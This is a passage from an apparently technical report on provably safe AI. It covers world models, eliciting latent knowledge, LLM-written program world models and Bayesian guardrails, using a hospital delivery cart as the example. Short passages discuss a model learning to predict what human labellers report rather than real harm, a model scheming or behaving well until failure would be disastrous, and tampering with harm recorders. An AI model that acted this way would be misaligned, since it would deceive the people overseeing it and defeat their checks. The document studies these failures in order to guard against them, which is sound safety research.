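Dalrymple and colleagues write that people must be able to trust the model's correctness, "which means that it ideally should be interpretable and understandable". The word "ideally" matters because trust requires evidence, and reading a model is only one way to get it. People trust weather forecasts, for example, mainly because past forecasts have been accurate.

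### Trusting a model that nobody can read

Greenblatt asked why a model that comes straight out of training, and that nobody can interpret, would provide any safety guarantee, and how anyone could use it to define harm. Skalse suggested training a black box to predict the variables in the definition of harm directly. For the cart, the network would take the positions and speeds of everyone nearby and the next command to the brakes, and return the probability that the cart touches someone. People would know what the output meant even though they couldn't follow the calculation. Skalse accepted that people might not trust the network much unless they also had a learning-theoretic guarantee, meaning a mathematical bound on its errors that follows from how people trained or tested it.

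The simplest way to bound the error rate is to test the finished network on fresh examples. The arithmetic is the same as for the brakes. After 14,978 correct predictions in a row, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.0002, whatever the network's size. But the cart's specification allowed only about one model error in 4 million steps, and showing with the same confidence that the network meets that limit takes about 12 million correct predictions in a row.

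The bound holds only for situations like those tested, and it is an average, so a route planner may still favor routes the model gets wrong. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a learned world model is safe. Errors can arise in observation, memory, prediction, plan scoring, action or later updates, and spread from one to the next. Being able to read the model gives people another chance to find these errors, though it doesn't remove them.

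To prove anything about a black-box network, a verifier also has to bound what the network can output, a problem covered in "Neural world models that can be checked or turned into code". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that an agent build a symbolic abstraction alongside its learned model, so that the verifier can work on the abstraction.

### Finding out what a network represents

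An output's name doesn't guarantee what the output measures. Suppose ward staff label the cart's training runs by watching video. In a few runs, a stack of linen hides a light bump from the camera, and the staff write "no collision". A network trained on these labels could learn to predict whether the cart touches someone, or whether staff who watch the video will report a collision. The two predictions agree whenever the staff are right. Where the staff are wrong, the second fits the labels better, so training favours it even though the hospital wants a network that predicts actual contact.

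A pressure sensor on the bumper solves this for the cart, because the labels no longer depend on what people can see. No similar sensor detects whether a conversation has harmed a patient.

AI safety researchers call the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. A network that predicts video well may have to represent the hidden bump somewhere in its internal numbers, because the bump makes the patient stumble a moment later. People would like to read the bump off directly, but they don't know which numbers represent it. If they train a second network to report it, the labels again come from people who couldn't see it. In the usual thought experiment, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a thief might fool the camera. Greenblatt pointed out that people can always train a network on the cases they can label. The difficulty is what it reports in the cases they can't label, especially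 if it behaves well until a failure would be disastrous.

Skalse replied by narrowing his claim to cases where people know the true values during training and use the model only in situations like those it was trained on. He also assumed that the world model itself would not scheme. He thought scheming unlikely if people train the model only to predict and not to act, though a model of people would have to represent schemers. Greenblatt doubted that prediction and action could be separated this way in practice, because reasoning well about the world itself involves pursuing goals. Neither had experimental evidence. The worry seems remote for a small model of a corridor, but Greenblatt's doubt is reasonable for a system that has to predict what chemists will do.

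Engineers can instead build a model with meaningful variables from the start. Greenblatt would count that as solving the problem rather than avoiding it, since somebody still has to find those variables. That can be hard, but it is easy for brakes and floors, because the friction coefficient has a definition and instruments can measure it.

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is much more hopeful about reading the models that AI systems develop internally, for two main reasons. First, according to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, efficient ways of dividing the world into concepts are largely a feature of the world, so different minds should converge on similar concepts. Second, many parts of an advanced AI, such as its planner, would have to look things up in the same world model, so the model should have a stable format. If researchers could work out that format,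 they might decode the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time.

The essay concedes that the evidence from existing systems is mixed. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. This suggests that the network had no single store of facts about Rome. The essay favors two explanations, that researchers haven't found the unified model yet or that it appears only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but for now a verifier can't use the hypothesis. A proof would also need more than a rough match between the network's concept of a collision and the hospital's.

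### The price of readability

Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a model of human behaviour, and perhaps of other very complex systems, can't be both readable and highly accurate. Greenblatt sees the same tension more widely. He would be excited by any readable model that predicts well on a hard task, such as guessing the next word of a text, and he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in building one.

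For a safety proof, though, a model's average accuracy matters less than whether its predictions cover every real case. "The friction coefficient is between 0.05 and 0.4" is a poor prediction for any particular floor, but it is easy to read and may well be true everywhere in the hospital. A neural network that estimates friction from camera images would be far more accurate on average, but could still be badly wrong about a new floor polish. The wide range means the cart has to allow 4 m for stopping. That may be acceptable in a corridor, but a drug model with equally wide ranges would probably be useless.

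Some of that loss is avoidable, because different jobs can use different models. The cart's planner can use the network's estimates to choose a quick route, while the verifier relies only on the readable range. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow one system to combine very rigorous models of its own sensors with weaker models of social life. They also suggest that language models trained on human programmers' code may write readable models by default (see "Language models that write world models as programs").

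### What reviewers miss

A model that people can read may still mislead them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people understand formal specifications, which many researchers call interpretable. It found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a notation for saying that something is "always" or "eventually" true. None of those papers had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

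Siu and colleagues showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a short formula that restricted how the blue team could move. Participants had to say whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan satisfied it at all. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. Half the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

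People tended to err toward approving formulas, which is the dangerous direction. They were mostly right about valid formulas and mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

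Only 13 of the 62 participants knew formal methods well, and the task used specifications, not world models. A professional review team would also have software. But the formulas had at most 49 symbols, and a world model for a hospital would be thousands of times longer. Much like an auditor, the participants had to work out everything that a set of statements permits. People seem to be bad at this and model checkers are good at it, so it makes more sense to let the software work out the consequences and ask people whether each assumption is true of the ward.

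Even that is slow for a large model. Suppose an AI writes a model with 10,000 assumptions, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each. The review takes 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. If 1 per cent of the assumptions are wrong and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those, ten wrong assumptions remain. A second reviewer would leave only one if the two made independent mistakes, but people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Some assumptions may also be harmless separately but wrong together, and there are about 50 million pairs to check.

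Proof software can often list the assumptions that a proof used, so reviewers can skip the rest. If the cart's proof uses 40 of the 10,000, the review takes ten hours. However, the list can't include a hazard that nobody put in the model. The developers of the verified servers could have read every line of their model without seeing limited memory mentioned. Reviewers are more likely to find such gaps if they walk along the corridor or read accident reports. An AI that searches for missing hazards could also help, provided that nobody takes its finding nothing as evidence that there are none.

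### Simple rules and complicated players

In the guaranteed-safe scheme, people may need to read the world model, but they don't need to read the policy. This is an advantage in chess, where the rules are much simpler than a policy that plays well.

Skalse argued that the advantage remains even if the model of the rules is a black box. Suppose a company wants to know that its chess AI can't lose within a given number of moves. It could hire people to play against the AI and train it on the games it loses, but those people may never think of the winning strategy. It could instead train a second network on the rules, estimate statistically how often that network is wrong, and verify the AI's play against it. Skalse expects the second method to give a much stronger guarantee. A position that is new to the chess AI need not be new to the model of the rules, because knights move the same way in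 every game. The company could also compare the model's predictions with each real move and stop the AI at the first mismatch.

He acknowledged that the chess AI might exploit errors in the learned rules. If those rules are wrong in 1 of 100,000 positions, then of the roughly 24 million lines of play after five moves by the opponent, about 240 would end in a position that the model gets wrong. Hand-written rules need not have this problem, and people may as well write them when they are as short as the rules of chess.

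Outside chess, a policy can be simpler than the world it acts in. "Brake whenever anything is within 6 m" is a one-line policy for the cart, and the ward around it is far more complicated. The engineers can still use a small model, because a proof about collisions needs only a few facts about the ward. But they can't replace the model with a readable policy, because the policy specifies only when the cart brakes, and the proof also depends on how far it slides.

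A model with short rules can still be unusable. The laws of physics are short, but nobody can use them to calculate a drug's effect on a liver. A chatbot's world consists largely of people, so a model of how they respond to any possible message could easily be more complicated than the chatbot.

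## Language models that write world models as programs

Several research teams have had language models write world models as ordinary programs, usually in Python and usually for games. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that the language model writes the program but plays no part in running it, so engineers can inspect, rerun and verify the program on its own.

### Propose, run, repair

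Most of these systems follow the same loop:

1. The system records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. People may add a description of the rules.
2. A language model writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. Ordinary software runs the program on the recorded transitions and compares its predictions with what happened.
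4. If a prediction was wrong, the software sends the mismatch to the language model and asks for a repair.
5. The loop ends when the program reproduces every record, or when the budget for calls to the language model runs out.

Suppose a record shows the delivery cart braking from 2 m/s to 1 m/s in a quarter of a second. The language model writes a program that subtracts 1 m/s at every braking step. Another record, from a wet floor, shows the cart slowing only to 1.75 m/s. The software returns this mismatch to the language model, which adds a rule for wet floors.

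The approach grew partly out of work on translating language into programs. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to translate sentences into statements in a probabilistic programming language, and separate software to calculate what follows from them. For instance, the software can work out who will probably win a tug-of-war match from the results of earlier ones. They described the paper as prospective and illustrated it with small teaching examples.

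*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) had the language model learn from experience as well. The system was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After 50 actions, GPT-4 had written a readable program that also worked on levels with more boxes. A language-model agent that chose its moves directly solved about 15 per cent of basic levels, and conventional reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training data almost surely included material about Sokoban. Their programs also could not represent chance or hidden information.

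WorldCoder also favours optimistic programs. When several programs fit the records, it prefers one in which the goal is reachable, so that the agent will try to reach it. This makes sense for a game but not for a safety proof. If the records don't show whether the fire door at the end of the corridor opens when the cart pushes it, WorldCoder favours a program in which the door opens. Engineers who want to prove that the cart never gets stuck need a model that allows for both possibilities.

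### A program for the cart

A world model for a safety proof could still be short. This one covers a single crossing, with speed in metres per second and load in kilograms:

```
def crossing(i, speed, load):
    if speed > 2.0 or load > 80:
        return "outside model"       # counts as unsafe
    person = choose("person", i)     # may or may not step out
    slip = random(0.00005)           # 60,000 clean test stops
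    if person and slip:
        return "collision"
    return "safe"
```

The `choose` line is the nondeterministic choice, and the `random` line is a draw with the stated probability. As in the earlier calculation with these better brakes, the cart passes even if somebody steps out at every crossing.

An auditor can ask for the records behind the figure of 0.00005. About 60,000 emergency stops without a slip would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. The auditor can also see that the model assigns no probability to people stepping out. The first test marks where the model stops being valid, and the hospital has to make sure that nobody can load 100 kg onto the cart.

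The most doubtful claim is in the last line. The program returns "safe" whenever the brakes hold, even if somebody has stepped out, so it assumes, without stating it, that the neural network always detects people in time. An auditor who asks what could make the last line false will probably find this assumption in a few minutes, because the program has only eight lines. Comparing the program with logs of ordinary runs would reveal the assumption only if the logs included a late detection.

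### Many small programs

For more complicated worlds, a single program becomes hard to write and repair. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have the language model write hundreds of small programs instead, each describing one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". If program *i* gives the next observation *o* a probability *p*ᵢ(*o*), the combined prediction is

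$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}.$$

The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the products to add up to 1. The system chooses the weights θᵢ that make the recorded observations most probable, and it deletes programs whose weights are close to zero.

For the cart, suppose that a program about brakes gives a slide a probability of 0.1 and another about wet floors gives it 0.6, both with weight 1. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for a slide and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for a stop. Dividing by their sum makes the probability of a slide 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. This may be a good compromise for prediction, but when either program could be right, a verifier needs an upper limit on the probability of a slide, which is 0.6 here.

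Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari video games, using a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each. Separate software turned each image into a list of objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a room full of hazards to reach a key, the combined program predicted the next observation correctly in 31 per cent of 1,000 test frames, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. Of the methods tested, only a planner using the combined program collected the key. A standard reinforcement learning method had no points after 20 million steps. In Pong, the planner lost by about 12 points on average, but the reinforcement learning method won by 17 after 20 million steps.

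Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that their model "tends to over-approximate the set of possible futures", but they don't mean that it is a sound abstraction in the verification sense. They add noise to every small program so that no outcome has a probability of exactly zero. A verifier that treated every outcome with a non-zero probability as possible would therefore have to allow nearly anything. If it used the probabilities instead, its estimates for rare outcomes would depend largely on how much noise the researchers added.

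They then remove scenes that look physically impossible, using constraints that the system also learns. This raised the planner's successes in Montezuma's Revenge from two to five out of nine attempts, while predictive accuracy hardly changed. However, if a constraint learned from such a short demonstration rules out something that can happen, a safety proof based on the model would be unsound.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn a model of a world with much more randomness from a single episode. It uses a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. The system, OneLife, models the game with small programs. Each program has a precondition that determines when it applies, and it predicts only a few features of the next state. When a zombie moves, OneLife adjusts only the weights of programs that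 made a prediction about that movement.

To test OneLife on rare events, Khan and colleagues scripted short scenarios covering all the game's main mechanics. At each step the model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where all the others broke the game's rules. It ranked the true state first 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent using PoE-World's method of setting the weights and 8.5 per cent for a model that treated all candidates alike. OneLife did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. It also correctly predicted which of two plans would work better in each of three tasks, for example that making a sword before fighting zombies beats attacking them immediately. So it was useful for choosing between quite different plans, even though it usually failed to identify the true next state.

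Both systems assume that, given what has happened so far, the features of the next state are independent. Suppose two visitors walking hand in hand have a 0.1 probability of stepping out together. A model with this assumption can give each visitor a probability of 0.1, but it then gives a probability of only 0.01 to both stepping out, a tenth of the true value.

Other systems try to keep repairs from fitting one record at the expense of the rest. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes generating several repairs for each error and keeping only those that also improve predictions on separate validation transitions. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), Curtis, Tang and colleagues have a language model propose short probabilistic programs for problems with hidden information, and compare the programs with the frequencies in the data. They tried this on toy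 problems, simulated grids and two search tasks with real robots.

### Cards, planning files and unfamiliar games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to ten board and card games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. They gave the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the written rules and records of five games played with random moves. Search software then used the finished program to choose moves.

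All the rules in their programs are deterministic. Dice rolls and card draws are the moves of an extra player called "chance", whose probabilities are known. The rules assign no probabilities to the opponents' moves. A verifier could therefore treat the dice and cards as random and the opponents as nondeterministic without changing the program.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the programs on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games. In some, a strong planner with access to the true rules chose the moves, so the tests covered more than random play. The language model wrote correct programs for the five games without hidden information. Its program for Leduc poker, a small card game, was right on 99.77 per cent of test transitions. Gin rummy was much harder because its scoring is complicated. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still failed at least a fifth of its tests on new games.

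In nine of the ten games, the resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. This is a good result for game-playing, but a poker model that is 99.77 per cent accurate makes a mistake about once in 435 transitions, whereas the earlier calculation for the cart allowed one in 4 million.

Researchers have also tested language models on PDDL, a standard language for planning problems that lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. *Text2World* (2025) tests 16 language models by comparing the planning models they generate with correct ones, rather than having another language model judge them. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) covers 20 language models. Most of them could write a grammatical description of a planning problem, but they did much worse at writing one that a planner could solve or that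 was equivalent to a reference version. These language models are now old, so their scores may not reflect how well current ones do. The benchmarks also need a correct reference written in advance, and none exists for a hospital corridor.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that come without instructions. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against everything observed so far, rewrites it in a simpler form and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58 per cent on the benchmark's measure of how efficiently a player acts compared with people. The agent could have reached that score with a program that was wrong about parts of a game it never needed, because the score measures how well the agent played.

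### A perfect score and a missing rule

A program can match every recorded transition and still contain an important error. Aguilar Martín (2026) demonstrated this with a small board game in the preprint *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. He added a tiebreak that decides the winner by counting pieces when the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decides only 2.5 per cent of games in random play but about half of the games between competent players.

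A program without the tiebreak rule passed a test on random games with 100 per cent accuracy and was right about more than 98 per cent of the states that a planner visited. But over 4,800 games against a planner with the true rules, a planner using a hand-made equivalent of this program scored 40.4 per cent, while an equal opponent scored 49.5 per cent. Programs that a language model had written without the tiebreak rule lowered the score by at least as much.

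If a rule comes into play in a fraction *r* of random games, then *N* random games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of missing the rule:

$$\text{danger} = \text{cost}\times(1-r)^N .$$

With *r* = 0.025, the chance of missing the tiebreak is 78 per cent with 10 test games and 8 per cent with 100. The loss from missing it was 9.1 percentage points, so using 100 games instead of 10 reduces the expected loss from about 7 points to less than 1.

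If the cart's brakes slip in 1 of 10,000 runs, there is a 55 per cent chance that the logs of 6,000 runs contain no slip. A language model given only logs without a slip could write a program in which the brakes never slip, and the program would match every record.

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, two language models of different sizes from the GPT-5 family encoded the rules they were given in words but did not work out the missing tiebreak, even from examples chosen to show it. He concludes that completing the written rules works better than adding examples. This may not hold for every system, because OneLife finds rules from transitions alone by asking the language model to explain each observed change separately. Still, if the engineers know that floors can be wet, telling the language model is clearly safer than relying on it to infer this from examples.

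Aguilar Martín found a similar gap in programs that infer hidden information. In a game he designed for the purpose, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks on random play and then lost every game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner, four checks failed and exposed the fault. A hospital has no planner built on the true rules of the corridor, but it can run a similar test by having staff deliberately step out in front of the cart.

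Checking a program's transitions also doesn't test whether it correctly describes what a system can see. In a version of tic-tac-toe with some information hidden, a generated program got every transition right but described the players' view of the board correctly in only 2 per cent of cases. Similarly, a program could reproduce every movement in the corridor but be wrong about what the cart's camera can see past a stack of linen.

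### What the tests would have to measure

A safety proof needs a program that allows every transition the real environment allows, or at least bounds the probability of the ones it leaves out. Most of the tests above instead check whether the program's predictions match the recorded transitions exactly. A program that predicts "the cart stops somewhere within 2 m" may be sound, but it would fail such a test because a range never equals a single recorded distance. The loop would send the program back for repair, and the language model would probably replace the range with a single distance that fits the logs.

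*SysMoBench* tests both for models that are too narrow and for models that are too loose, which is better suited to safety. Engineers could do the same for the cart. The program would have to cover every logged stop and still be precise enough to prove that the cart meets the safety specification.

Of the three needs, these experiments measured only the coverage of rare transitions, and that only partly. Khan and colleagues scripted rare situations, and Aguilar Martín measured the effect of missing one. He also proves a bound on the errors that random tests can miss, but it is essentially the earlier calculation for clean test runs and also doesn't cover a planner that searches for unusual routes.

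None of the experiments proved that a generated program was a sound over-approximation of its environment, or required a program to indicate its limits of validity, as the cart program does by returning "outside model". For a very small game, a computer could establish that a program is correct by comparing it with the true rules in every position. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has only 5,478 positions that can occur in play. A corridor has no such rules to compare a program with, so the engineers still need measurements.

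### Programs that are right for the wrong reason

The wet-floor example shows how a repair can fit the data but get the cause wrong. If cleaners mop at night, all the records of long stopping distances may come from after 10 p.m. The language model could then write a rule that brakes are weaker after 10 p.m., which fits the records as well as a rule about water. That rule fails the first time the cleaners come in the afternoon. Separate validation records won't reveal the error if they come from the same weeks.

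The problem is worse if the language model names the variable `floor_wet` but sets it from the clock. An engineer would expect that name, so a reviewer may not check how the program calculates the value. A proof that the cart slows down whenever `floor_wet` is true would still be valid, but it wouldn't guarantee that the cart slows down on a floor that is wet in the afternoon. To catch this, somebody has to wet the floor, measure it and see whether the variable changes.

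A misnamed variable is harder to detect when its true value is hidden. In one set of experiments, Lehrach and colleagues gave the language model only what a single player could see. For each game, the program it wrote had to invent a hidden history that would reproduce that player's observations. In Bargaining, a negotiation game, the invented histories matched the observations in every training test but in only 67 per cent of tests on new games. Even a perfect match would not show that a variable named after the opponent's hand held the opponent's actual cards, because the program could be tracking something else that produced the same observations.

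Language models also bring in outside knowledge that may not apply. When WorldCoder modelled Montezuma's Revenge, its program let the player fire bullets, which is possible in many similar games but not in this one. An error like this is harmless to a safety proof if it only adds behaviours, but dangerous if it removes a hazard, for instance by assuming that hospital doors always close behind people because most do.

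The WorldCoder program for that game had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly freely. PoE-World's program captured how the player moves on platforms and ladders, but had more than 4,000 lines. At five minutes a line, an auditor would need about two months of full-time work to read it. Reading the small programs one by one would not be enough either, because each prediction depends on the weights of all the programs that apply. An auditor may approve a rule about wet floors without noticing that a rule with a larger weight nearly cancels it.

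Rodionov's agent rewrites its programs to make them simpler, which should help auditors and may also remove rules that fit the data by accident. But a preference for short programs favours dropping rules about rare events. If the logs contain no brake slips, deleting the rule about slips shortens the program without making it less accurate on those logs. Engineers can prevent this by marking human-written hazard rules as fixed and letting the language model simplify the rest.

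### Languages for driving scenarios and shared diagrams

Another way to keep models short is to use a language designed for the subject. *Scenic* (2020) introduced one for the surroundings of robots and self-driving cars. A Scenic program describes a family of scenes, such as a disabled car blocking a road, by giving probability distributions for where things are and how they behave. It can also state constraints that must hold in every scene or in most scenes. Software draws scenes from the program and passes them to a driving simulator. In a case study, training images produced this way improved a neural network that detects cars.

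*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that any program in the language Scenic can serve as a model of a car's environment, because it has an exact mathematical meaning. Researchers now use language models to write these programs, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write them for the simulator CARLA. An engineer can check a page of Scenic much more easily than the equivalent simulator code, because Scenic has ready-made terms for lanes, pedestrians and common driving behaviours.

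A Scenic program describes only the scene and how its participants behave. The simulator calculates how the tyres grip and where the cars end up, so any error in its physics affects the results. The tests also cover only the scenes that the software tries. Suppose a program lets the car in front brake at anything from 2 to 8 m/s², with equal probability, and the car under test crashes only if the braking exceeds 7.9 m/s². Then 100 random scenes miss the crash about 19 per cent of the time. *ScenicRules* (2026) notes that software can search such ranges as well as sample them. A search should find this crash quickly, but a search that finds no crash doesn't prove that none is possible, whereas the proof behind the RSS following distance covers every pattern of braking up to the limit.

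CatColab is a web tool for building models collaboratively, made by the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation. Users choose a formal language for each model, such as causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show which factors increase or decrease others. The tool encodes which elements each language allows and can search a diagram for feedback loops.

A diagram for the hospital might show that trust in the cart makes nurses look less often, that looking less leads to more near misses, and that near misses reduce trust. A language model could propose these arrows, and a ward nurse who can't read Python could object that new staff arrive every month and have never seen a near miss. But the arrows don't show how strong each effect is, so the engineers have to add numbers and find evidence for them before a verifier can use the diagram to check a collision limit.

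## Learning a distribution over causal theories

If all the cart's long stops happened at night on freshly mopped floors, a program in which the late hour causes the stops fits the records as well as one in which wet floors cause them. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, wants an AI system to keep both explanations. It would hold many theories at once, weight each by how well it explains the data, and reject an action if a plausible theory predicts harm. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach because many machine learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations.

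### Three theories of a long stop

Suppose the engineers consider three theories:

- *Chance*: one stop in ten is long, whatever the conditions.
- *Night*: the brakes weaken when the building cools, so half of all stops are long at night and 1 in 100 by day.
- *Water*: half of all stops are long on a wet floor and 1 in 100 on a dry one.

The manufacturer sells the floor as non-slip, so the engineers give *Water* a low prior. They then test the cart on a wet floor at night. It makes five stops, and the first three are long. Bayes' rule gives each theory *T* a new weight, its *posterior*, in the light of the data *D*:

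$$P(T\mid D)=\frac{P(T)\,P(D\mid T)}{\sum_{T'}P(T')\,P(D\mid T')} .$$

*P*(*T*) is the theory's prior, *P*(*D* | *T*) is the probability it gave to the data, and the sum runs over all the theories.

Somebody proposes a run the next afternoon, just after the cleaners have mopped. Suppose there is a 0.002 probability that a person steps out so close to the cart that it would hit them if it made a long stop.

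| Theory | Prior | Probability of the data | Posterior | Collision probability on the afternoon run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance* | 0.5 | 0.00081 | 0.025 | 0.0002 |
| *Night* | 0.4 | 0.03125 | 0.780 | 0.00002 |
| *Water* | 0.1 | 0.03125 | 0.195 | 0.001 |

The average collision probability, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.0002. The cart's limit is 0.0005, so a verifier that used the average would approve the run. But if *Water* is true, the collision probability is twice the limit.

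A more cautious verifier ignores theories whose weight is below a threshold and uses the worst figure among the rest. With a threshold of 0.1, it uses *Water*'s figure of 0.001 and rejects the run. With a threshold of 0.2, only *Night* is left and the verifier approves the run. A credal set would avoid the threshold by dropping the weights, but the verifier would then have to allow for every theory in the set, however badly it fitted the records.

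The engineers can also test the cart on a wet floor in the afternoon with nobody nearby. The weight on *Water* rises to 0.99 if two stops are both long and falls to 0.06 if neither is.

### A bound on the true risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the others may outvote that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. The remaining task is to exclude the theories that the data have made implausible without excluding the right one.

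They prove bounds for two situations. In both, the theories must form a finite or infinite list that includes the true theory with a prior above zero, and the bounds use the exact posterior.

If the records are independent draws from an unchanging source, and no two theories predict the same distribution of records, the true theory's weight tends to 1. The verifier picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory outweighs every other, the chosen theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, or its product would be smaller. The theorem doesn't give the number of records this takes. For the cart, records from wet nights would never be enough, because *Night* and *Water* make the same predictions about them, so their weights stay at 4 to 1.

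A more general bound allows conditions to change and the system's own actions to affect the data. The verifier ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the resulting set *S*, the true theory *T*\*, harm *H* and the proposed action with its circumstances *x*. If α < δ*P*(*T*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time,

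$$P(H\mid T^*,x,D)\;\le\;\max_{T\in S}P(H\mid T,x,D).$$

Unusual records can lower the true theory's weight, but the proof shows that the probability of it ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. Similarly, a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1/20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set, and the maximum over the set is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

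Suppose *Water* is true and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence. *Water*'s prior is 0.1, so α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The engineers don't know which theory is true, so they have to base α on the lowest prior among the theories they want to cover.

Bengio and colleagues also apply the bound to unreliable records of harm, such as records that leave out the bumps ward staff missed on video. A theory about real harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the recorder works. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the recorder first fails. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the recorder as harmful, the verifier can therefore reject the first attempt to tamper. After a failure, the records fit the theory about recorded harm better, although it is the wrong one.

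### A test with exploding bandits

Their experiment uses a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list specifies which features earn a reward. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. Every reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The team ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

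A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. The team compared the cautious rules with a guardrail that used the posterior average and one that knew the true theory:

- With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every arm. There were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it blocked few arms and explosions were frequent.
- With α in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.
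- The rule designed for independent records was about as conservative as the general rule with a low α, although the records here were not independent.

Even the guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 0.1 per step. If every step carries that risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps is about 93 per cent.

Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only to values of α near those at which the guardrail blocked almost everything. With a larger α, the estimates were still often high enough, and more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

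The experiment clearly shows the trade-off between caution and usefulness, but it doesn't show that the cautious rule achieves a better trade-off than the simple average. It is also small enough for a computer to update all the theories exactly.

### Sampling theories that nobody can list

Exact updating soon becomes impossible. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to draw causal arrows between ten variables without creating a loop, and each allows many choices for the strength of each effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to sample theories from the posterior without listing them all.

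A *generative flow network* is a neural network that builds a theory in steps, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a causal diagram. A finished theory's score is its prior probability times the probability of the data under that theory. Training adjusts the probability of each step so that the network produces each theory with probability proportional to its score.

For the three theories above, the scores are 0.0004 for *Chance*, 0.0125 for *Night* and 0.0031 for *Water*. Suppose the network first chooses between theories in which long stops have a particular cause and theories in which they don't. The theories with a cause have 97.5 per cent of the total score, so it should choose that branch 97.5 per cent of the time, and then choose *Night* 80 per cent of the time and *Water* 20 per cent. It therefore produces *Water* with probability 0.975 × 0.2 = 0.195, which is its posterior.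 Bayes' rule is hard to use directly because it requires the total score over all theories, but researchers can calculate a single theory's score without that total.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* works with a population of theories, here written as probabilistic programs:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 programs from the prior.
2. When a new record arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that record.
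3. Copy programs with large weights and drop those with small ones.
4. Make random edits to the copies, accepting or rejecting each edit in a way that preserves the posterior, and wait for the next record.

Researchers can combine the methods by using a trained network to guide the sampling and then training the network on the samples. Language models that write world models as programs could presumably suggest edits too.

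The population's weights converge to the posterior as the number of programs grows without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the flow network to converge to the posterior too as it gets larger and trains for longer, and they suggest estimating the remaining error by sampling.

These methods guarantee little after a fixed amount of computation. A theory with a prior of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 initial draws. If later records support it, a random edit may eventually produce it, but nobody can predict when. A flow network may give almost no weight to a branch that it never explored in training, and a small error on the branches it did explore doesn't rule this out.

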